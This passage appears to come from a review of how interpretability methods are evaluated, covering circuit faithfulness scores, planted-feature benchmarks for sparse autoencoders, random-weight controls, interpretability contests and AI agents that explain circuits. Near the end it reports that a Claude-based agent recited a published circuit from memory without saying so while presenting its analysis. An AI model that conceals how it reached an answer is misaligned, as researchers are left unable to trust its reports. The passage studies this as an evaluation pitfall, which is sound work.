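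They also showed that the choice can change the ground truth. For example, one Tracr network calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its attention head needs the position of each token, which it receives through a direct connection from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt of equal length, so resampling preserves this information and the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing the values with zeros removes the information, so the connection becomes essential.

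An earlier comparison of discovery methods included this connection in the reference circuit but searched with resampling, and no method recovered the circuit completely. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit appropriate for resampling and applied all three methods to individual connections, every method recovered it perfectly. The earlier failures were partly due to using a reference circuit that didn't match the resampling search.

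Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher has also chosen an ablation method. For IOI, they suggest ablating with zeros if the circuit should include the decision to produce a name at all, and with averages if it should only explain which name the network picks. This weakens the claim that a circuit that scores better under zero ablation is simply worse, because it may be a better answer to a different question. The study by Geng and colleagues is still useful because it holds one standard fixed and measures how much performance a researcher can lose by selecting circuits with another.

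### Overlap, errors and other measures

Comparing a circuit's components with a reference does not avoid the problem. EAP had seemed reliable because its circuits shared many components with published ones, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) found that such circuits could still be unfaithful. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. Other methods did better because they gave a high score to the essential edge from the input to the first MLP. Leaving out one such edge can disable a circuit while hardly changing its overlap with the reference.

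Hanna and colleagues tested circuits from nine tasks on one another's prompts and found a correlation of 0.86 between component overlap and faithfulness. But this came largely from pairs with very high or very low overlap. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming the category of a thing had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference.

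In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, where 1 is perfect, but reproduced only 15.2% of GPT-2's errors when averages replaced the ablated activations. With optimal constants instead, it reproduced 10.0%. GPT-2 made only 225 errors on one set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always gave the correct name would match it on 99.1% of those prompts. The published circuit's Q of 99.0% in the study by Geng and colleagues therefore gives almost no information about whether it reproduces GPT-2's errors.

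Adding 63 omitted pairs of attention head and position to the published circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions of the same size did worse, so this result is stronger evidence that specific signals were missing than the 96 repairs are. It also suggests that some of what looks like background may belong in the circuit.

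Some formulas for faithfulness also reward circuits that overshoot the network. A common one divides the circuit's performance by the network's, after subtracting the network's performance on an altered prompt from both. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give an example in which the network scores −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the altered one, while the circuit scores 0.10. The formula gives (0.10 + 0.16)/(−0.04 + 0.16), or about 2.2. A researcher who simply looked for the highest value would prefer this circuit to a perfect one, which scores 1. Wu and Barez instead use

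1 − min(|network − circuit| / |network − altered|, 1),

which penalises deviations in both directions and gives this circuit a score of 0.

Some researchers respond by reporting several measures. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides six. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored faithfulness, accuracy, necessity and size separately, and compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. This test is a useful minimum, but it does not help researchers choose between two good circuits.

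Adding scores helps only if their errors differ. Besides F, Geng and colleagues tried two scores based on how strongly a circuit favors the correct answer. All three were calculated from the same ablated runs. Among discovered circuits for the four ordinary tasks, all three scores ranked the circuit with the lower Q first in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%).

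## Planted features for sparse autoencoders

Reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders can mislead, much as faithfulness scores do for circuits, but showing this requires knowing the true features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, and the networks in InterpBench have too few features for a useful test. Some researchers have therefore generated artificial activations directly from features they chose, without a network.

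### How the activations are made

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, plant 16,384 features in activations of 768 numbers each. Every feature is a direction, which is a list of 768 numbers with a total length of 1. An activation h is the weighted sum of all the features plus a fixed offset b:

h = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and cᵢ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. On average, about 34 features are present at a time.

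There are 21 times as many features as dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. The typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour (0 means a right angle). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

The program draws a random number for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds make the most common feature fire in 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.

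Two thirds of the features also form 128 family trees. A child can fire only when its parent does, just as something can be a dog only if it is an animal. Children of the same parent never fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does.

A small version has three features in two dimensions and no offset. The features are "animal" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0, 1) and "red" at (0.6, 0.8), and dog is a child of animal. If animal has a strength of 5 and dog a strength of 4, the activation is 5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (5, 4). If animal has a strength of 2 and red a strength of 5, the activation is the same, because 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so we can't tell which is right from this activation alone. An autoencoder has to find the features from patterns across many activations.

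### Scores for directions and for firing

The benchmark's first recovery score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares directions. The scoring program pairs each of the autoencoder's learned features, usually called latents, with a different true feature. It chooses the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity, ignoring sign, then averages these similarities. Suppose an autoencoder has learned three latents for the small example.

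| Latent | Animal | Dog | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B = (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| C = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The best pairing is A with animal, B with dog and C with red, so the MCC is (1.00 + 0.96 + 0.96)/3, or 0.97. A high score is easy to get in two dimensions, because almost any direction is close to one of the features. In the benchmark's 768 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the nearest true feature.

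The second score measures whether each latent fires when the true feature closest to it in direction is active. As with circuit edges, false alarms lower precision and misses lower recall. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). The next table gives made-up counts for 100 activations.

| Feature (latent) | Feature present | Latent fires | Both | Precision | Recall | F1 |
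|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal (A) | 40 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dog (B) | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Red (C) | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The average F1 is 0.74, well below the MCC, which shows that an autoencoder can have nearly the right directions and still identify poorly which features are present.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an autoencoder has exactly the right feature directions but returns the wrong strengths. Three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the last two point in opposite directions, so they cancel to leave 0.2. The autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. Cui and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model,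 the best autoencoder recovers the features if they hardly ever occur together, but not in general.

### The best reconstruction and the worst firing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because they expect autoencoders for language models to have too few latents as well. MCC averages over the 4,096 pairs, so an autoencoder could miss three quarters of the features and still score 1.

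They compared five architectures, which differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents low. The standard one penalises the total size of the latents. BatchTopK keeps only the largest values across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka works like BatchTopK but must also reconstruct the activations from only its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, which encourages it to learn general features first. Matching Pursuit chooses its latents one at a time.

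The table gives the results with 25 active latents per activation, from Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* documentation.

| Architecture | Variance explained | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 83.5% | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| JumpReLU | 79.5% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 79.2% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 77.9% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Standard | 76.5% | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Variance explained is R² applied to the reconstruction. A researcher using this score would choose Matching Pursuit, which has the lowest F1, and rank Matryoshka fourth, although Matryoshka is best on both recovery scores.

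The size of Matryoshka's lead depends on the number of active latents. With 20 active latents instead of 25, the F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU rises to 0.82 while Matryoshka's falls to 0.86, and BatchTopK is slightly ahead on MCC. Decode Research reports both settings because users can choose whichever works best for their autoencoder. But users working with a language model have no F1 score to guide that choice.

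None of the autoencoders detected features nearly as accurately as the activations allow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained an ordinary classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these classifiers had an average F1 of 0.974. They had the advantage of training on labels for when each feature was present, but their success shows that accurate detection is possible despite the overlap between features.

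### How Matching Pursuit hides its mistakes

At each step, Matching Pursuit picks the latent that best matches what remains of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution. In this example, the activation is again (5, 4), but this time it is made from animal and dog, and we assume the autoencoder has learned all three directions perfectly. The match is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in the activation and the latent's direction, so for red it is 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2.

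| Step | Remaining activation | Animal | Dog | Red | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | 5 | 4 | 6.2 | red |
| 2 | (1.28, −0.96) | 1.28 | −0.96 | 0 | animal |

After two steps, the remainder is (0, −0.96), whose squared length is about 2% of the activation's. The reconstruction is nearly perfect, but it includes the absent feature red and leaves out dog.

A simpler encoder that kept the two largest matches from the first step, red at 6.2 and animal at 5, would make the same mistake. But its error would be 36%, so training would strongly discourage this choice. Matching Pursuit's second step compensates for most of the error that the first step causes, which leaves little for training to correct.

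Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar effect on a large scale. They varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same, so the features overlapped more when there were fewer dimensions. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance even though its MCC and F1 fell, while the other architectures explained less. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between directions, and suggest that this is why more sophisticated encoders have rarely beaten simple ones in practice. On a language model, researchers would have seen the better reconstruction but not the fall in MCC and F1, because the true features are unknown.

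### When the autoencoder is large enough

The autoencoders in these tests had too few latents to represent every feature, which encourages them to blend several features into one latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and training autoencoders with 3,200 latents. They set the autoencoders to use 20 latents at a time, which matched the average number of active features. The features fired independently.

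When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

TopK recovered 99.9%. It uses exactly 20 latents for every activation, whereas BatchTopK uses 20 on average and can vary the number between activations. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit left TopK less room to find alternative solutions. They did not test this explanation, and it is slightly surprising because the true number of features per activation was rarely exactly 20 (its standard deviation was about 4.5). TopK's success still shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features.

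In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Optimizing for reconstruction favors common features, since a rare one contributes little to the average error. This is a serious weakness because a safety researcher may care most about something a model rarely represents.

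Crowding was severe in this test, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. Explaining only 67% of the variance might also have raised suspicion here, because the true features and strengths would explain 100%. With a language model, though, nobody knows how much the true features would explain.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included, was clearly the best. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, which came last despite ranking first in the earlier table. One likely reason is that this score averages over the true features, so missing ones lower it, while MCC counts only the pairs. Matryoshka may learn fewer features but learn them more cleanly,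 though differences in training settings could also explain the result.

### Controls with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions on real language models, where the true features are unknown. In the first version, each latent has a fixed random direction, and training can change only which inputs activate it. In the second, the encoder that determines those inputs is random and fixed, while training adjusts the directions and firing thresholds. In the third, training can change the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

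If a score is good evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's features, the fully trained version should score much better than the others. The table shows results for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most useful latent, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as a city's country, without altering others, such as its language.

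| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The trained autoencoders explained variance significantly better than the random versions in all 30 comparisons across two models. They were also significantly better at concept detection in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the random versions match the trained ones is therefore too strong, since their summary uses whichever random version did best on each score. The gaps are still worryingly small. An autoencoder with random directions can come within 0.03 of a trained one on concept detection, so a good result on that test is weak evidence of recovery.

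The version with the best causal editing score is also less random than it sounds. Each latent's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but that leaves up to 36% of its squared length free to change. This is enough for a latent to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction. Chance would give only about 0.1 in a model of this size, even for the closest of the 73,728 latents. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which lets a latent reach a similarity of at most 0.31 with such a feature, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681. This stricter test is better evidence that the score can be high without accurate directions.

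Another option is to randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well as those for trained transformers, both on reconstruction and on how well a language model could describe what each latent responds to. A random transformer still passes on information about the words it receives, so a latent that fires on one particular word can be real and easy to describe, even though it cannot reflect anything the model learned.

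*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such controls. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because a standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes similar false findings for most kinds of interpretability tool. In its own small example, a classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from the activations of a BERT model with random weights.

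The paper recommends running the complete analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question. Randomising all the weights tests whether a finding depends on training. Randomising one block, or using a partly trained version of the network, allows a narrower comparison. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05, so the controls need not take much computation. Linear regression served a similar purpose in ERBench, where its score showed that a partial match meant little.

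*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing a random control a low bar. The control can reveal that a tool finds structure where there is none, but a tool that passes may still have returned one of several explanations that fit equally well. Planted features are a harder test because a latent has to match a particular direction.

### Using planted features to test the benchmarks

For language models, researchers commonly use the tests in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Its scores are substitutes for recovery, so they should rise when recovery improves. Chanin (2026) checked this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* with 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench, covering five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin helped create both benchmarks.

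The audit built artificial versions of three tests. Sparse probing tests how well one or more latents detect a concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most closely tied to one concept and checks whether this harms detection of that concept more than detection of related ones. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading clue, such as gender when predicting profession, and checks whether removing the latents tied to the clue corrects the classifier.

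The table shows how closely the ranking by each score agreed with the ranking by MCC, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse. "Few", "more" and "most" mean 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for the other tests.

| Test | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
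| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The combinations in the second row include features that are probably too rare for the autoencoders to learn. Sparse probing tracked recovery best, but it saturates easily. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every autoencoder, although the autoencoders' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP was useless at its usual setting of 10 latents. At the same setting, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders had a higher SCR score than a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features, although SCR otherwise looks acceptable there. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to score worse.

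Results on Gemma-2-2B suggest the same conclusion. With 500 latents, TPP and SCR scores fell as Chanin trained autoencoders for longer, which would imply that training makes the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these scores to evaluate autoencoders.

These two tests did detect one problem that sparse probing missed. Chanin shuffled the directions of an autoencoder trained on Gemma, so that each latent fired as before but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The scores for sparse probing and for how well a language model could describe the latents stayed at 0.86 and 0.79, because neither test uses the directions. But SCR fell from 0.21 to zero, TPP from 0.05 to almost zero, and the causal editing score from 0.70 to 0.29.

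Chanin could not check causal editing or the descriptions against planted features, because both need real text. The findings for the other tests depend on how the features were planted. Across three variants of the benchmark with different firing rates or strengths, SCR's agreement with MCC at its usual setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These figures are rough because each variant had only five trained autoencoders.

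### Are real activations sums of directions?

All these experiments assume that activations are sums of a few directions, each standing for one feature. This assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, may be wrong or incomplete. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as positions on a circle, with no single direction standing for Tuesday. An autoencoder that recovered planted directions perfectly could still divide that circle into arbitrary pieces.

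Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this limitation and present their benchmark as a best case. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions, so an autoencoder that fails on a benchmark built to satisfy that assumption is unlikely to succeed on a language model. This is a good argument for taking low scores seriously, but it doesn't justify trusting a method because it scores well.

Even a low score should be interpreted carefully, because the planted features could be harder to recover than real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how many features to plant, how often they should fire or how much they should overlap, because nobody knows these quantities for a language model. They also conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders, not the hypothesis. Their results show that the autoencoders are a bottleneck, but cannot rule out that the hypothesis is one too,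 because it was true in every test.

Several of the benchmark's results match earlier findings on language models, which is the best evidence that it is realistic. In language models too, Matryoshka autoencoders did well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit reconstructed well but did poorly on SAEBench, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK were about equally good. In both settings, ordinary classifiers detected concepts better than autoencoders did, and allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision.

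This agreement is encouraging, but it concerns broad patterns that were already known when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed the benchmark, so it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new architecture would be. The first two matches also rely on SAEBench, and Chanin later found two of its scores unreliable.

TopK's success with planted features may not carry over to Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one on Gemma, and concluded that its success with planted features was an artifact of the simplified setup. Their evidence does not establish this, because they judged TopK on Gemma with the same scores that they had found unable to identify good features. We cannot tell from those scores whether TopK recovers more of Gemma's features than the other architectures do.

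## Contests and AI agents that must state the planted function

A tool can find every component of a circuit without revealing what the circuit computes. Some tests therefore require a written answer, such as a rule or a program. Such an answer is more useful than a list of components, but it is also easier to produce without looking inside the network, because someone may guess it from the network's behaviour or remember it from a publication.

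### Two secret labelling rules

In February 2023, Stephen Casper trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged others to recover the rules and explain how the networks worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, spending about 24 working hours on each. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper argues that researchers too often pick tasks that suit their methods. The solvers could not do this because Casper had set the tasks.

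The first network classified images of handwritten digits. Casper's rule compared each image with one particular picture of a 1 by adding up the differences in brightness over all pixels. Images very close to the picture or very far from it got one label, and those in between got the other.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, examined a layer of 200 neurons. They found 48 that responded to images resembling a 1, 31 that responded to images resembling the negative of a 1, and 121 that did nothing useful. Ablating the 31 neurons reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images resembling the negative, while ablating the 48 hardly affected it. Zero ablation did not work because the 31 neurons had a resting level below zero, so setting them to zero pushed almost every image towards the same label.

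The rule they submitted looks different from Casper's. It multiplies each pixel's brightness x by c − 0.5, where c is the brightness of the same pixel in the picture, and adds up the results. Images with a middling total get one label and the rest get the other. But if c is exactly 0 or 1, then

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − 0.5).

For x = 0.8, both sides equal 0.2 when c = 1 and 0.8 when c = 0. Casper's distance is therefore a constant minus twice the submitted total, except for small differences at the picture's grey pixels. Casper confirmed the answer, though a judge who compared the two formulas literally would have rejected it. The answer matched the network's own labels on 96.2% of images.

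Casper published the picture as a hint but later regretted it, because one person used it to find the rule just by playing with the network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also used the hint, though Casper is confident that they would have succeeded without it. Once the picture was public, a correct rule was no longer evidence that someone had analysed the network's internals, so solvers had to explain the mechanism to show that they had.

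### A rule the network had not learned

The second network, a transformer, received two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112. The secret rule started with z = 0 and changed z in four steps.

| Step | For x = 4 and y = 9 | z |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 if x² < 200√y | 16 < 600 | 3 |
| Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x | 81 < 1,200 | 1 |
| Round x^1.5 down, add its remainder after division by 8, subtract 5 | 8 has remainder 0 | −4 |
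| Add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and z < −3 | 9 < 129 and −4 < −3 | 1.5 |

The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise, so this pair gets a 1.

The network labelled 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly, apparently without learning any of these formulas. In a second post, also called *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe two internal scores. Each value of x and y raises or lowers each score by a stored amount, and the network answers 1 only if both scores pass a threshold. The stored amounts alone reproduced 91.5% of the network's labels. They concluded that the network had mostly memorised the training examples and interpolated between them, so nobody could realistically read the original rule from its weights.

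Casper had asked for pseudocode, but accepted this answer "with an asterisk" because the explanation was thorough and left little room for improvement. Casper also drew the pessimistic conclusion that if networks often interpolate instead of learning a program, we may learn little about a subject from even an excellent explanation of a network trained on it.

Accepting the answer was right, because Casper had planted the rule in the training labels, not in the network. Insisting on pseudocode would have penalised a good account of the mechanism. But someone whose tool had failed could also claim that there was no rule to find, so that claim needs evidence. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn provided some evidence by resampling every signal that their explanation treated as irrelevant. The network still gave about 94% of its original answers.

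### Describing functions from the outside

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of contest into a benchmark with over 2,000 functions. A language model runs each function on inputs it chooses, then describes the function in words, code or both.

Half the functions, such as ax + b or a sine wave, take numbers. Some of these have added noise or an interval where the values are wrong. Most of the others change strings, for example by reversing a word and replacing a letter. The rest imitate parts of a language model. One gives high scores to words about road transport, and another maps countries to their capitals except on one continent. A second language model, Vicuna-13B, produces the outputs of these last functions by following hidden instructions.

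Code for a numeric function passes if its mean squared error is below 10% of the function's mean squared value. Code for a string function must produce exactly the right strings. An evaluator model tests each description by reading it and choosing which of three examples fits. One example comes from the true function and two from other functions, so random guessing succeeds a third of the time.

| Functions | Answer scored | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70b |
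|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | code | 33% | 1% |
| Strings | code | 23% | 1% |
| Strings | description | 82% | 33% |
| Concepts | description | 56% | 34% |
| Factual relations | description | 78% | 47% |

These models are long out of date, but the two rows for strings still show how much the scoring method matters. A vague description is often enough to pick the right example out of three, but code has to get every letter right. Llama-2 often invented a function's outputs without running it, and its descriptions of string functions scored no better than guessing.

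The test for numeric code can also be too lenient. One function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 evaluated it at every whole number from −50 to 50 but wrote code that places the fall between −6 and 0. At x = 3, the function returns 9.7 and the code returns 0.7. The squared error, averaged evenly over the test range of −128 to 128, is only about 4% of the function's mean squared value, so the code would pass.

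FIND gives the model under test no internals to examine. Schwettmann and colleagues chose this design because nearly every automated interpretability method includes a step that describes behaviour from inputs and outputs. A high score would show that a model can perform this step, which is close to symbolic regression with freely chosen data points.

### From a recurrent network to Python

A method can also derive the program from the network itself. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues do this for recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly on test data. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers.

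Next, MIPS looks for integers or bits in the hidden state. Suppose one number in the hidden state takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so the values can be written as 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, and the network may be storing the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS replaces hidden states with such integers, which turns the network into lookup tables. Symbolic regression then finds short formulas for the tables, partly with the brute-force search from AI Feynman, and MIPS inserts the formulas into a Python loop.

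For a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS interpreted these as the latest output digit a and the carry b. If the next two digits are c and d, the program is

new a = b XOR c XOR d, and new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

This is the method children learn for adding by hand, but in binary. The clusters are unlabeled, so the four pairs of bits can be assigned to them in 24 ways. MIPS tries all 24 and keeps the shortest program. The other programs would produce the same outputs, so the neat interpretation depends partly on this preference for short programs.

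MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where a solution had to be correct on all the test data. For the adder, Michaud and colleagues also used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program correctly adds any binary numbers. The success rate measures only program extraction, because they had already discarded tasks that no network learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks but missed 13 that MIPS solved, so the methods complement each other. The comparison doesn't show which is better, because GPT-4 Turbo was given only two example lists per task, far less data than the networks had.

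These checks compare the program with the task, so they do not test whether its variables match the original network's hidden state, which MIPS has already rewritten. For a network that sums the last five numbers, MIPS without the rewriting step produced lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190". With that step, each variable holds one of the five numbers. Both programs are correct, but the readable one describes an equivalent network whose hidden state MIPS has converted to different coordinates.

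### Programs from ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers trained in the usual way. They use a variant of RASP, the language that Tracr compiles into weights. They first translate the whole network into a program, which requires treating its normalisation layers as linear. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this program would have 16,201,616 lines. They then use ablation to find which parts they can remove, and where possible replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "select the previous position". The resulting three-line program counts the characters and favours the most common one.

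Nobody planted these programs, so Huang and colleagues compare each program's answers with the network's, requiring a match at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. This is a better standard than correctness on the task, but a program can meet it, as a faithful circuit can, without reproducing any of the network's mistakes.

The method worked much better on networks that could handle strings longer than those in training.

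| Type of task | Networks that handled longer strings | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 of 8 tasks decompiled | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Huang and colleagues do not count the failures in the last column against the method, because they think these networks probably contain no short program. This is plausible, and something similar happened in Casper's second challenge. But the method can also miss a program. It succeeded on networks that check brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 levels deep and failed at 3 levels, where the linear approximation broke down. It would be surprising if, of these networks, only the 3-level one lacked a short program. Running the method on networks with planted programs would help show how often it misses one.

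### Agents that remember the answer

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used AI agents to run interpretability experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper. The agent did fairly well, but so did a version of Claude that received a fixed set of experimental results and ran no experiments of its own.

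When asked directly, Claude could recite the published IOI circuit from memory, including the positions and roles of individual attention heads. It had not mentioned knowing the circuit while analysing it, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms. Its answers also contained mistakes, so an agent may have memorised a circuit even if its wording differs from the paper's and its score is imperfect. For another circuit, which tracks objects in boxes, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments.

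To find out how much the Claude agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were shuffled, then fell sharply. The results therefore influenced the answers, but memory may still have contributed substantially, because misleading results may have led Claude to reject an answer it remembered. The stability at lower noise is also ambiguous, since Claude could have remembered the answer or recognised the pattern despite the noise.

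The published answers were not always reliable either. One paper describes a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that correctly rejected that description could lose marks.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when heads that the agent has grouped together are more interchangeable than heads from different groups. Across five tasks, the groups from the original papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups averaged −0.18 or lower. Although the score doesn't rely on a human description, an agent that recited the published groups would still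 get the same score as those groups. The score also tests only the grouping, so an agent could describe every group wrongly without lowering its score.

### Agents that guess from examples

Testing agents on planted circuits can avoid the problem of memorisation, because few people have written about these circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues used 84 InterpBench networks and left out IOI because an agent might remember it. The agent receives the planted circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It must choose one of five role labels for each component, describe the component in words and state the overall task. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts.

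| Model running the agent | Correct labels | Description score (0–1) | Correct tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The label scores look closer than they are because always choosing the most common label would be right 44% of the time. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, which partly accounts for its results.

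The task score is weak evidence that an agent has analysed the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified as many tasks as their own agent running on the same model, but intervened on only 15 of the networks. For four others, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Its labels and descriptions were worse than those from their agent, so the scores for labels and descriptions depend more on the analysis.

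A stricter test would use pairs of networks with the same behaviour but different planted programs. Sun and Toneva's networks for checking a list of ten numbers would suit this, since some sort the list and others count duplicates. An agent that relied only on the examples could not tell which program a network used.

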